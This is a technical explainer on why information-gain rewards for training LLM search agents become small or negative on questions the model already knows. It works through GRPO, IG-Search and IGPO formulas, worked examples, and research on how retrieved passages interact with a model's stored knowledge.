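# Why information gain misleads as a reward when a model already knows the answer

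## Search agents, rewards and what a model already knows

A search agent is a language model that writes search queries, reads the results and then answers a question. Developers train such agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training updates the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Information gain is one such score. It measures how much the retrieved documents raise the model's probability of the correct answer. This score misleads when the model could have answered without searching, because the probability starts high, has little room to rise, and can fall even after a sensible query.

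### The search loop

Many current agents follow the design described in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The model first writes out some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between a pair of special markers. When software detects the closing marker, it sends the query to a search engine and inserts the results into the text. The model then continues with the retrieved documents in its context (the text on which its next words depend), and either searches again or writes a final answer. A limit on the number of actions ends attempts that never reach a final answer. A rollout is one complete attempt at a question, including all its searches and the final answer.

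In *IG-Search*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained the agent with an information-gain reward and added a step to this loop in which the model writes a short summary of the evidence after each retrieval. Each query returns three documents from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and a rollout may contain at most five searches. The models are small by current standards, mostly with 3 or 7 billion parameters.

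### What a model knows before it searches

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from its weights without reading any document. An answer can also come from retrieved text, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) calls non-parametric memory. Models do not always use the documents they are given. The same paper cites experiments in which models ignored the retrieved text and relied on their parametric knowledge.

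The obvious way to test a model's parametric knowledge is to have it answer closed-book, with no retrieved documents in its context. A question it can answer correctly this way is a known question for that model, and a question it needs retrieval to answer is a knowledge-gap question.

Labelling a question "known" or "unknown" is crude, because the label can depend on the question's wording and on whether the model thinks before it answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates storing a fact from recalling it. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it when given the passage that originally preceded it. It counts the fact as known only if the model usually answers correctly across four questions about it, two in each direction (which band first played at this club, and where did this band first play). The leading models tested had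 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first reasoning at length. *AdaSearch* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a more practical rule. It samples several closed-book answers and calls the question answerable from memory if the share of correct ones reaches a threshold.

The share of questions a model can already answer varies by benchmark. Jin and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both test on the same seven question-answering benchmarks. Questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA typically need one lookup, while those in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, Musique and Bamboogle need a chain of lookups. Answering without search, the 3-billion-parameter model in Liang and colleagues' comparison gets 28.8% of TriviaQA right and only 2.0% of Musique. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found that factual recall improves with a model's parameter count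 and with how often a topic appears in its training data.

An agent that has the answer in memory may still search for it. Lin and colleagues re-examined a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model and found that it searched on every question, although it got 27.6% right when they made it answer from memory alone. Larger models can answer more from memory, even on tests built to require browsing. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), recent models with all tools removed solved between 19.7% and 44.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a hard web-search benchmark. That count is generous, since a question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts succeeded, but it suggests that questions a model can already answer are not limited to small models and easy trivia.

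The set of questions a model can answer from memory also changes during training. *SAAS* (2026), a method for reducing needless searches, builds on the observation that a model may learn to answer questions from memory that needed outside evidence earlier in training. A comparison in *IG-Search* is consistent with this, as reinforcement learning without a search engine raises the 3-billion-parameter model's score on TriviaQA from 28.8% to 45.5%. Some of that rise may just come from better answer formatting, which strict string matching rewards.

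### Reading a probability off the model

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. These probabilities can be used to score a fixed answer without having the model write anything. The scorer appends the gold answer, which is the reference answer stored with the training question, to the context. It then reads off the probability of each answer token given the context and the answer tokens before it.

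Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. In practice people add logarithms, which comes to the same thing and avoids vanishingly small numbers. Both *IG-Search* and an earlier method, which Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026) presented in *Information Gain-Based Policy Optimization*, then divide by the number of tokens. For an answer $a$ of $L$ tokens in a context $C$, the log-likelihood is

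$$\ell(a \mid C) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p(a_j \mid C, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}).$$

The division corrects for length. Every extra token multiplies the total probability by a number below one, so long answers look improbable merely because they are long. If a model gives each token a probability of 0.8, a one-token answer gets 0.8 and a six-token answer gets about 0.26, but both have the same average log-probability. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that the average depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so two models that give an answer the same probability can still get different scores. Comparing one model's scores for the same answer in two different contexts avoids this problem.

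Log-likelihoods computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. Zero means certainty, and every other value is negative. Raising $e$ to the log-likelihood gives the probability. *IG-Search* includes two examples, both measured while the model had irrelevant documents in its context. For a question the model already knew, the year the Eiffel Tower was completed (1889), the log-likelihood was -0.18, a probability of about 0.84. For a knowledge gap, the name of the father of "the father of modern experimental psychology" (Maximilian Wundt), it was -3.54, a probability of about 0.03.

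Because of the averaging, 0.84 is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and the probability of the whole answer may be lower. For example, if the tokenizer splits 1889 into four digits, the full year has a probability of about 0.49.

### How rewards become updates

In reinforcement learning, the model is the policy, which determines how likely each continuation is given the text so far. The training program scores what the policy does with a number called the reward. Search-R1 uses an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The reward is 1 if a rollout's answer exactly matches the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Some later systems give partial credit for words that overlap with the gold answer.

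A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Shao, Wang and colleagues dealt with this in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) by comparing rollouts on the same question with one another. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of rollouts for each question and computes an advantage for each one:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

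Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the group size and std is the standard deviation. The advantage is a signed weight that makes the rollout's text more likely in future if it is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Take a group of five, the size used in *IG-Search*, in which two rollouts answer correctly and three do not. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation about 0.49, so each correct rollout gets (1 - 0.4)/0.49, or about +1.22, and each wrong one about -0.82. The five advantages sum to zero. (This uses the standard deviation with $G$ in the denominator, as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With $G-1$ instead, the convention in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the figures become about +1.10 and -0.73. Nothing of substance changes.)

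Now suppose all five rewards are equal, whether all 1 or all 0. Each reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, so all five advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the update pushes the model from the wrong rollouts towards the right ones, and that this push is scaled by the group's standard deviation. The model therefore learns the most from a group split evenly between right and wrong rollouts.

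GRPO with an outcome reward gives the same advantage to every token the model wrote in a rollout. Search-R1 excludes the retrieved documents from the update because the model did not write them, but the reasoning, queries and final answer all receive the same advantage of +1.22 or -0.82.

### Why designers wanted a reward for each search

That uniformity is a problem when the aim is to teach searching. Suppose one rollout writes a precise query that retrieves the right document, while another writes a vague query, gets mostly irrelevant text, and still arrives at the same answer. Both receive the same reward, so training cannot favour the better query. The problem gets worse as rollouts grow longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment methods, puts typical agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns and notes that one bad tool call on the third turn receives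 the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

Groups that fail together are the other complaint. *IG-Search* illustrates this with a question about who directed the film that won the Academy Award for Best Picture in 1994, for which the gold answer is Robert Zemeckis. One rollout searches for that year's winner and retrieves a passage naming both *Forrest Gump* and Zemeckis. It then gets lost in a second search and answers with the film's producer. Another searches for "best picture movies", learns that the award dates from 1929, and ends up guessing Steven Spielberg. All five rollouts in the group are wrong, so both of these get an advantage of zero, and the good opening query earns nothing. (The question is ambiguous, as it happens. The ceremony held in 1994 honoured *Schindler's List*, which Spielberg did direct. The reward only checks against the stored answer.)

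This was common in the *IG-Search* training runs. Every rollout failed on about 58% of the questions in the batch at the first training step, and still on 10% at step 200, when training ended. Bay and Yearick's analysis indicates why such groups are so common. If a model has probability $p$ of answering a question correctly, $G$ independent rollouts all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a question the model gets right one time in twenty, every rollout fails in about 77% of groups of five.

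The formula is symmetric, so a question the model gets right nineteen times in twenty produces unanimous groups as often as one it gets right once in twenty, but these groups are mostly all correct instead of all wrong. Wang and colleagues list both kinds of group as reasons to add a reward at every turn. But that reward then supplies a training signal on questions the model already knows as well as on hopeless ones, and on the known questions the outcome reward may do little to counteract it.

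Outcome rewards are still the norm. In October 2026, *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) described most search-agent systems as relying on a single right-or-wrong reward at the end. Rewarding each search separately requires a measurement at each search, and the usual ways to get one take a lot of labor or computation. Human or machine annotators can label the intermediate steps, a separately trained model can judge them, or the trainer can replay the rest of the rollout many times from each step and count the successes. The model's own log-likelihood of the gold answer takes much less work to obtain. It requires only the question and answer already in the training set, and it gives a number after every search, even in a rollout that ends in failure.

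Information gain, however, is a proxy, a quantity that training measures and rewards in place of the target. The target is what the designer wants training to improve, in this case how well the agent searches. An exact-match reward is already a proxy, as the Spielberg answer shows, and the general worry about optimising proxies is known as Goodhart's law. Zhang warns specifically against treating information gain as the causal contribution of an action. Measuring that contribution would mean returning to the same point in the rollout, taking a different action, letting the attempt run to its end, and comparing the final rewards. Information gain instead measures the rise in the model's confidence, which may not match the action's effect on the final reward.

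## How information gain is defined and computed

An information-gain reward is a difference between two log-likelihoods of the gold answer. The scoring model computes one with the retrieved documents in its context, and the other in a baseline context, which holds whatever the designer wants to compare those documents with:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{docs}}) - \ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{base}}).$$

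Here $a^*$ is the gold answer and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a gain of 0.69 nats means the documents doubled the typical token's probability, and -0.69 means they halved it. Because $\ell$ is a per-token average, a gain of 0.5 means a one-token answer became 1.6 times as probable, but a six-token answer became 20 times as probable.

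The measurement in effect forces the model to answer immediately. In their method, IGPO, Wang and colleagues append a stock sentence stating that there is now enough information to answer, followed by the gold answer in the usual answer format. The reasoning already in the rollout stays in the context, but the model cannot add to it, so a fact it could have recalled after more thought may look like one it lacks.

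When a question has more than one accepted answer, Liang and colleagues score up to three variants and average their log-likelihoods. If a passage triples the probability of one of two variants and halves that of the other, the gain is only about 0.20.

### Choosing the baseline and the scoring model

In IGPO the baseline is the rollout as it stood one turn earlier, and the current policy does the scoring:

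$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \ell(a^* \mid \text{rollout up to turn } t) - \ell(a^* \mid \text{rollout up to turn } t-1).$$

When the gains are summed over a rollout, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the log-likelihood of the answer after the last search minus its log-likelihood given the question alone. Training treats each gain as a fixed number, so the model cannot raise its reward by adjusting the scored probabilities directly. One pass over the rollout can score a copy of the answer at every turn, so computing the gains adds less than 0.02% to the time of a training step.

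A turn, however, contains reasoning and a query as well as search results. Liang and colleagues object that IGPO lumps these together. If the model recalls the answer and writes it down before searching, the answer's log-likelihood should rise whatever the search returns.

Wang and colleagues also tried using the change in probability instead of log-probability. With probability, a rise from 0.03 to 0.16 gives the same reward as a rise from 0.80 to 0.93, which is 0.13. With log-probability, the first gives 1.67 nats and the second 0.15, so the reward is concentrated on questions where the model initially gave the correct answer a low probability. Log-probability also led to slightly better training results. The 7-billion-parameter model had an average word-overlap score of 60.2 with log-probability and 59.4 with probability, and the 3-billion one scored 48.9 and 48.0.

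IG-Search isolates the documents by keeping everything up to and including the query and replacing only what comes after it, namely the retrieved documents and the model's summary of them. The replacements come from randomly chosen searches for other questions in the same training batch. With three such random sets, the gain is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \ell(a^* \mid C_t^{\text{real}}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \ell(a^* \mid C_t^{\text{rand},j}).$$

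The scorer is the policy that produced the rollout. The reasoning and the query appear in both contexts, so the difference reflects the documents and the summary. Liang and colleagues use random documents instead of deleting the originals because deletion would also shorten the context and shift the position of everything in it, which may itself change the probability. The extra scoring takes about 15 seconds of a 251-second training step.

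Their main experiments train Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter open model, for 200 steps on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each rollout also earns a reward for word overlap between its final answer and the gold answer, and another if its summaries contain the gold answer. The trained model reaches an average exact match of 0.430 on the seven benchmarks, against 0.403 for the same system without the gain reward. The IG-Search average had a standard deviation of 0.005 across three random seeds, so the improvement is unlikely to be noise. IG-Search sets small gains to zero, shrinks negative ones and compresses very large ones before using them, so this result does not test the raw formula.

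Scoring one exact string has an obvious weakness, which is that a model may know the answer and prefer to phrase it differently. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, score meanings instead. Their system, InfoReasoner, samples 12 answers to the question with the retrieved evidence and 12 without it. A separate language model groups answers that imply each other, so that "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" count as one. The probability of a group is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and the gain is

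$$r_t = \log p(c^* \mid \text{question and evidence}) - \log p(c^* \mid \text{question alone}),$$

where $c^*$ is the group that matches the gold answer. This takes far more computation than scoring a short string, because the model has to generate every sample. Taken literally, the formula also has no value when none of the samples is correct, so any implementation needs a floor. That case should arise mostly on knowledge-gap questions. On a known question most samples land in the correct group with or without evidence, and the gain is again close to zero.

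The scoring model can also be separate from the agent. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) computes the gain since the previous turn with a frozen reference model, a copy that training never updates. The agent in this setting picks numbered documents from a fixed collection instead of writing queries. Dou gives three reasons for freezing the scorer: the reward does not drift as the policy changes, the training algorithm already keeps such a copy to stop the policy from straying too far, and the results are reproducible.

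When the policy itself is the scorer, the gain for finding a fact tends to shrink as the policy is trained on that fact. A frozen scorer isn't updated, so it keeps rewarding the agent for retrieving the fact even after the policy can answer without it. But freezing also keeps the reward for a given document stable, so the better choice of scorer depends on whether the designer wants to reward finding good evidence or searching only when necessary.

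Information gain values from different methods are not interchangeable. Dou reports raw gains from -17 to +29 nats, whereas gains below -3 are rare in IG-Search. Dou's formula does not divide by answer length, which may account for part of the difference.

### A question that takes two searches

Liang and colleagues work through the Wundt question. The model first searches for "father of modern experimental psychology" and gets a passage about Wilhelm Wundt that also names his parents. With this passage in the context, the log-likelihood of "Maximilian Wundt" is -2.07. With random documents instead, it averages -3.59. The gain is the difference, 1.52, which means the typical token's probability rises from about 0.03 to 0.13.

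The model then searches for "Wilhelm Wundt father" and finds a passage describing Maximilian Wundt as a Lutheran minister. The log-likelihood is now -0.41, compared with -1.15 when random documents replace this second passage. The baseline keeps the first search with its original documents, so the gain of 0.74 measures only what the second search added. The second query is as well-formed as the first and targets exactly the missing fact, but its gain is half as large. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the answer having already appeared in the first passage.

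There is also a rise that neither gain covers. After the first search the log-likelihood was -2.07, and the baseline for the second search is -1.15, although that baseline contains no new relevant documents. What it does contain is a line of reasoning in which the model sets out to find Wilhelm Wundt's father, followed by the new query. Restating the question in this simpler form probably explains most of the improvement of 0.92. IGPO would include it, and would credit the second turn with about 1.66 where IG-Search gives 0.74. (The figure is approximate, since IGPO puts its stock sentence before the answer.)

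The gain that IG-Search uses to reward a query also depends partly on how well the model summarises the results afterwards. Liang and colleagues print a shorter version of the example, in which the model answers after one search. The query and the passage are the same, but the model's summary already mentions Maximilian, and the gain is 1.72 instead of 1.52. The random baselines are nearly identical, at -3.54 and -3.59.

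### One result and the average over results

In a footnote, Liang and colleagues point out that their quantity is not Shannon's information gain. It is a log-likelihood ratio, evaluated at one answer for the documents that one search happened to return. Shannon's theory starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty over all possible answers:

$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log p(a).$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and largest when every answer is equally likely. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used entropy to measure how much information an experiment can be expected to provide. He took the entropy before the experiment, subtracted the entropy after it, and averaged over the possible results, weighting each by its probability beforehand. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web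 Content Distribution Matching*, apply the same definition to search queries. An agent has to choose a query before it sees the results, so it can maximise only the expected gain.

Lindley proved that this average is never negative, but a single result can still leave the experimenter less certain than before if it is surprising enough. The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are called "information gain". In *A Note About Negative Information*, Gureckis (2021) admits to having said on Twitter that information gain could not be negative, even though a table in a paper Gureckis had co-written contained a negative value for a single result.

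A drawback of using entropy as a reward is that it doesn't depend on which answer is right. Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, illustrate this with a program that reads handwritten digits. It starts with a probability of 0.1 for each digit, then sees an image of a zero and raises the probability of zero to 0.952. Entropy falls by 3.02 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats), even if the image is mislabelled as a three. The log-ratio at the labelled digit is +3.25 bits with the correct label and -7.11 bits with the wrong one. Hu and colleagues chose to reward the log-ratio for a similar reason. Rewarding a fall in entropy would also reward a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer.

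That sensitivity is a good reason to score the gold answer, but it also makes the reward depend heavily on that answer being correct. In the 1994 Best Picture example, the query that found *Forrest Gump* had a gain of 1.58. If the gold answer had been Steven Spielberg instead of Robert Zemeckis, the same query would probably have had little or no gain.

### What holds for an ideal reader

The log-ratio has a guarantee of its own, which resembles Lindley's. Imagine a reader who assigns a probability $p(a)$ to each answer, knows how likely each document $d$ would be if each answer were true, and updates by Bayes' theorem. The gain at the true answer is then

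$$\log \frac{p(a^* \mid d)}{p(a^*)} = \log \frac{p(d \mid a^*)}{p(d)}.$$

The right-hand side compares how likely the document is if $a^*$ is true with how likely the reader thought it overall. A textbook section, *3.11 Reference posterior distributions*, traces the use of log-likelihood ratios as a measure of information to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950, and the step of averaging them to Kullback and Leibler in 1951. Averaging the gain over documents, each weighted by its probability given the true answer, yields

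$$\sum_d p(d \mid a^*) \log \frac{p(d \mid a^*)}{p(d)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid a^*) \,\|\, p(\cdot)\big) \geq 0.$$

This is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it cannot be negative. Turning the fraction upside down flips the sign of the sum. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and the average of $p(d)/p(d \mid a^*)$ is at most 1, whose logarithm is zero. The flipped sum is therefore at most zero, so the original is at least zero. Dividing by the number of answer tokens, as the training methods do, changes the result's size but not its sign.

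Suppose a reader gives the favoured answer a probability of 0.9 and its only rival 0.1, and the favoured answer is in fact true. Document A turns up with probability 0.8 if the favoured answer is true and 0.4 if it is not. For document B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6. The reader therefore expects A with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76. After reading A, the reader's probability for the favoured answer is 0.72/0.76, or about 0.947, and the gain is log(0.947/0.9) = +0.051. After reading B, it is 0.18/0.24 = 0.75, and the gain is -0.182. Since the favoured answer is true, A turns up with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so the average gain is 0.8 × 0.051 - 0.2 × 0.182, or about +0.005.

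The table also shows the case where the reader's favoured answer is wrong and the rival is true, and the fall in entropy for comparison. All values are in nats.

| | After A | After B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain at the true answer, reader right | +0.051 | -0.182 | +0.005 |
| Gain at the true answer, reader wrong | -0.642 | +0.916 | +0.293 |
| Fall in entropy, reader right | +0.119 | -0.237 | +0.048 |
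| Fall in entropy, reader wrong | +0.119 | -0.237 | -0.095 |

The reader expects to be right nine times in ten. Weighting the averages accordingly gives 0.033 for both the fall in entropy and the gain at the true answer, and this value is Lindley's expected information. Within each case, the two measures differ. When the reader is wrong, the fall in entropy is negative on average because the evidence rightly makes the reader less sure, while the gain at the true answer is clearly positive.

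Nearly 90% of the expected information comes from the possibility that the reader is wrong. Someone who is fairly sure of an answer searches mostly to catch a mistake. But the model is right on known questions, so the gain measured in training corresponds to the average of +0.005, which excludes the value of catching a mistake.

### Where the guarantee stops

The result holds only if the documents appear as often as the reader expects. Gureckis calls this the difference between "subjective" and "empirical" information, and cites simulations by Fred Callaway in which the prior is so wrong that the gain can be negative even on average. In the example, document B should appear 20% of the time when the favoured answer is true, and the average gain falls below zero if it appears more than about 22% of the time. If the reader had started with a probability of 0.1 for the true answer, B would have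 to appear about 37% of the time before the average gain fell below zero.

A search engine may not return documents at the rates a model expects, and language models, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, do not perform ideal Bayesian updating. They prove that the expected fall in entropy is non-negative under ideal updating, but their training rewards the log-ratio that a search actually produces, which misleading documents can make negative. They consider the negative reward useful because it discourages searches that confuse the model.

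That is reasonable when the documents are misleading. But document B is ordinary evidence that an ideal reader interprets correctly, and it still produces a negative gain one time in five when the reader is right. A negative gain therefore does not by itself show that a query was bad or that the model misread the results.

*Changes in Utility as Information* defines the information in an observation as the change it makes to a decision-maker's expected utility. This change may well be negative, and the paper raises the question of whether the decision-maker should then regret having looked. Good proved in 1967 that choosing to look at free evidence before deciding never lowers expected utility for someone who updates by Bayes' theorem and then takes the best available action. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz builds on this proof to justify the principle that people should base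 their beliefs on all the evidence they have. By this standard, consulting a source that might return B is sensible even when it does return B.

A training program, however, scores the result of a search, not the decision to search. In IG-Search the retriever and the document collection are fixed, so the same query always returns the same documents. If a sensible query returns something like document B, sampling that query again will not average out the bad result.

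## Why the gain is small or negative when the model knows the answer

Liang and colleagues show three searches from their training runs. In each one, the query is sensible, the retrieved passage is relevant, and the model then answers correctly. The gains are 0.13, 1.72 and -0.24. The table shows the log-likelihoods used to calculate these gains, in nats, with the probability per token in brackets.

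| Question | Gold answer | Random documents | Retrieved documents | Gain | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris | -0.28 (0.76) | -0.15 (0.86) | +0.13 | 0.28 |
| Father of the father of modern experimental psychology | Maximilian Wundt | -3.54 (0.03) | -1.82 (0.16) | +1.72 | 3.54 |
| Year the Eiffel Tower was completed | 1889 | -0.18 (0.84) | -0.42 (0.66) | -0.24 | 0.18 |

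The model didn't know the answer to the Wundt question, and the documents multiply that answer's probability per token by 5.6. It already knew the other two answers, and the documents multiply the probability by 1.14 for Paris and by 0.79 for 1889. Judged by the gain alone, the Wundt query is 13 times as good as the Paris query, and the Eiffel query is worse than choosing documents at random.

### The most a query can earn

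A log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, which puts a ceiling on the gain:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{docs}}) - \ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{base}}) \;\leq\; 0 - \ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{base}}) = -\ell(a^* \mid C_{\text{base}}).$$

The maximum gain depends only on the baseline. On the Eiffel question, documents that made the model completely certain of 1889 would have produced a gain of 0.18, the most any query could achieve. (Rewording the query would shift the baseline slightly, because the query appears in both contexts.) The gain has no lower limit. If the documents had cut the probability per token to 0.01, the gain would have been about -4.4.

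The Paris search gained 0.13 of a possible 0.28 (46%), and the Wundt search gained 1.72 of a possible 3.54 (49%). Because these percentages are so close, nearly all of the thirteenfold difference between the two gains comes from how probable the answer was before each search.

The maximum gain is small even when the model is well short of certain. If the model gives the answer a probability per token of 0.61 or more in the baseline context, no documents can produce a gain of more than 0.5 nats. This is also the threshold for IG-Search's dead zone, a rule that sets small gains to zero.

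In IGPO, the same limit applies to a whole rollout. The rewards for all its searches add up to at most the answer's negative log-likelihood given the question alone.

A low ceiling can come from an answer the model has already written, rather than from parametric knowledge. In the Paris example, the model writes that the capital of France is Paris, adds that it will verify this, and then searches. IG-Search keeps that reasoning in both contexts, so the baseline of 0.76 is the probability of a word the model has just written and could copy. If it had written "Lyon" instead, the baseline for "Paris" would probably have been lower and the ceiling higher, even with the same knowledge in the weights. The printed Eiffel example has no reasoning before the query, so its baseline of 0.84 is closer to a test of memory.

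### Do competing facts cause the negative gains?

The ceiling keeps gains small but cannot make them negative. To explain negative gains, Liang and colleagues propose a second cause, which they call dilution. According to the Eiffel passage, construction ran from 1887 to 1889 and the tower was the centrepiece of the 1889 World's Fair. In their account, these competing facts reduce the probability of "1889", while random documents do not affect the model's memory.

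The example supports this less well than it first appears. The fair took place in 1889, so mentioning it repeats the gold answer. The scored context also includes the model's own summary, which gives 1889 as the tower's completion date. In the text Liang and colleagues print, "1889" appears three times after the query and "1887" once. An ideal reader would become more confident in the gold answer after seeing this passage.

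The size of the drop is also hard to explain by 1887 alone. Suppose the tokenizer splits years into digits. Then 1887 and 1889 share their first three tokens, so 1887 can take probability from 1889 only at the fourth. The gain is an average over four tokens, so a gain of -0.24 means a total loss of 0.96 nats. If 1887 caused all of it, the probability of the final 9 would have fallen to 0.38 or less. The model would then be more likely to write some other digit than 9 directly after a summary saying 1889, which is difficult to believe. Other dates, in parts of the documents that the example leaves out, could have lowered the probability of earlier digits. Some of the loss may also be unrelated to dates. For instance, the model may now be more likely to begin its answer with "March" or "In".

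A direct test would take little compute. One could delete "1887" from the passage, leave everything else in place and score the answer again. If dilution is the cause, the gain should rise. One could also score the passage without the summary. Liang and colleagues report no experiment of this kind. They did train a version in which the baseline replaces the documents but keeps the original summary, and its average exact match was 0.428, against 0.430 for the standard version. That comparison measures the trained model's accuracy and doesn't show what happens to the gain on known questions.

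Averaging over several accepted answers can also produce a negative gain, without any loss of knowledge. Take a question that accepts "Netherlands" and "Holland", and assume that each is a single token. With random documents the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05. The retrieved documents consistently use the first name, and the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.01. The model is now more likely to answer correctly, 0.98 against 0.95, but the average log-likelihood has dropped from -1.55 to -2.32, a gain of -0.77. (The numbers are invented. How often this happens in training is unknown.)

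### How documents change answers a model already knows

Researchers have studied how memory and context interact mostly outside search training, by comparing a model's answers with and without a passage. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) kept only the facts each model already got right, then asked again with a passage added. When the passage stated the same fact, the models behaved much as they had without it. A search on a known question usually confirms what the model would have said, so this result fits a gain near zero.

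The models did worse when they had to combine the passage with something they remembered. Some questions about artificial organisms needed one fact from the passage and one from memory, and offered "unknown" as an answer. Adding the passage raised the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-4o chose "unknown" from 36% to 60%, and Qwen 2-7B's rate from 40% to 81%. When both facts were in the context, these rates dropped to 8% and 29%. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, as its rate fell from 66% to 46% when the passage was added.

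Cheng and colleagues conclude that models suppress their parametric knowledge when they have a text to rely on. This suggests an alternative to dilution. A relevant passage may switch the model from recalling to reading, whether or not it mentions any competing facts. An obviously unrelated passage might do so less, although Cheng and colleagues found some suppression there too. (Their often-repeated figure, that models disregard their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases, is for scientific knowledge. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, cites it as if it held across all three domains tested.)

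Few of these experiments use documents that a search engine actually returned, but *URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) does. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice versions of eight benchmarks, and the ceiling appears in the model's accuracy. On ODEX, a programming benchmark, the model was right 88% of the time without retrieval, and seven of the eight retrieval methods lowered that slightly, to between 83 and 86%. The eighth, which relies on a weaker model, scored 28%. On LCA, another coding benchmark, the model scored 21% without retrieval and 82% with the best method.

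Nguyen and colleagues also measured confidence by counting how many answer options they had to keep for the right one to be among them about 90% of the time. On ODEX, this number rose from 1.66 without retrieval to between 1.68 and 1.77 for six of the methods. This loss of confidence is small, but it is the sort of effect we would expect from dilution, and it occurred with real documents. On HealthVer, a benchmark of health claims, two methods made the model more confident on questions it had already answered correctly without retrieval, so retrieval does not reliably reduce a model's confidence in what it knows.

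False passages have much larger effects. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma-2b, a small Google model, a coherent paragraph that argued for the wrong capital city. The probability of the correct capital was then about 0.03. If it had been 0.8 beforehand, the gain would be -3.3. They also switched off parts of the network one at a time. Removing almost any part made the correct capital less likely when there was no passage, but more likely when the model had the false paragraph. The same components seem to serve both recall and reading, which makes it less plausible that a context could leave a model's memory untouched.

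Large models are also vulnerable to false context. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, instructed GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and disregard the passage. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence on 450 PopQA questions, and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time. When the prompt also included its earlier answer, it still switched on 98.2% of the questions it had originally got right.

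Committing to an answer first made some difference. When GPT-5.5 had given its own answer in a previous turn, it adopted the false one 84.0% of the time (94.6% for obscure subjects and 71.0% for popular ones). The model in the Paris example had also committed to an answer before searching, and the fact was very well known, so its answer was probably among the hardest to strengthen or weaken.

Training changes how much a model relies on its documents. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested this with deliberately misleading passages. On one such test, accuracy was 25.8% with the question alone and 8.1% with the passage. Ordinary GRPO training with passages in the prompt raised accuracy with the passage to 19.7%. The gain on a known question may therefore change during training even if the documents and the stored fact stay the same.

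These experiments show that the gain can be very negative on a known question. They are weaker evidence of how often that happens, because a Wikipedia search seldom returns an essay arguing for the wrong capital. Augenstein (2025), in the lecture *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, warns that synthetic datasets exaggerate the role of conflicts that are rare in retrieved text. Augenstein also reports that false contexts override a model's knowledge of facts that never change, such as the year a tower was finished, more easily than its knowledge of facts that change. The Eiffel passage is true and relevant but mentions an extra date, so it falls between the cases that researchers have tested.

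### Do random documents leave memory intact?

The dilution account also assumes something about the baseline, namely that the model's memory works normally when it is reading random documents. The gain can be split into two effects, each measured against a context with no documents:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \big[\ell(a^* \mid \text{retrieved}) - \ell(a^* \mid \text{none})\big] - \big[\ell(a^* \mid \text{random}) - \ell(a^* \mid \text{none})\big].$$

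The first bracketed term is usually much larger than the second when a search succeeds on a knowledge-gap question. If the model already knows the answer, both terms are small, and the effect of the random documents can determine whether the gain is positive or negative.

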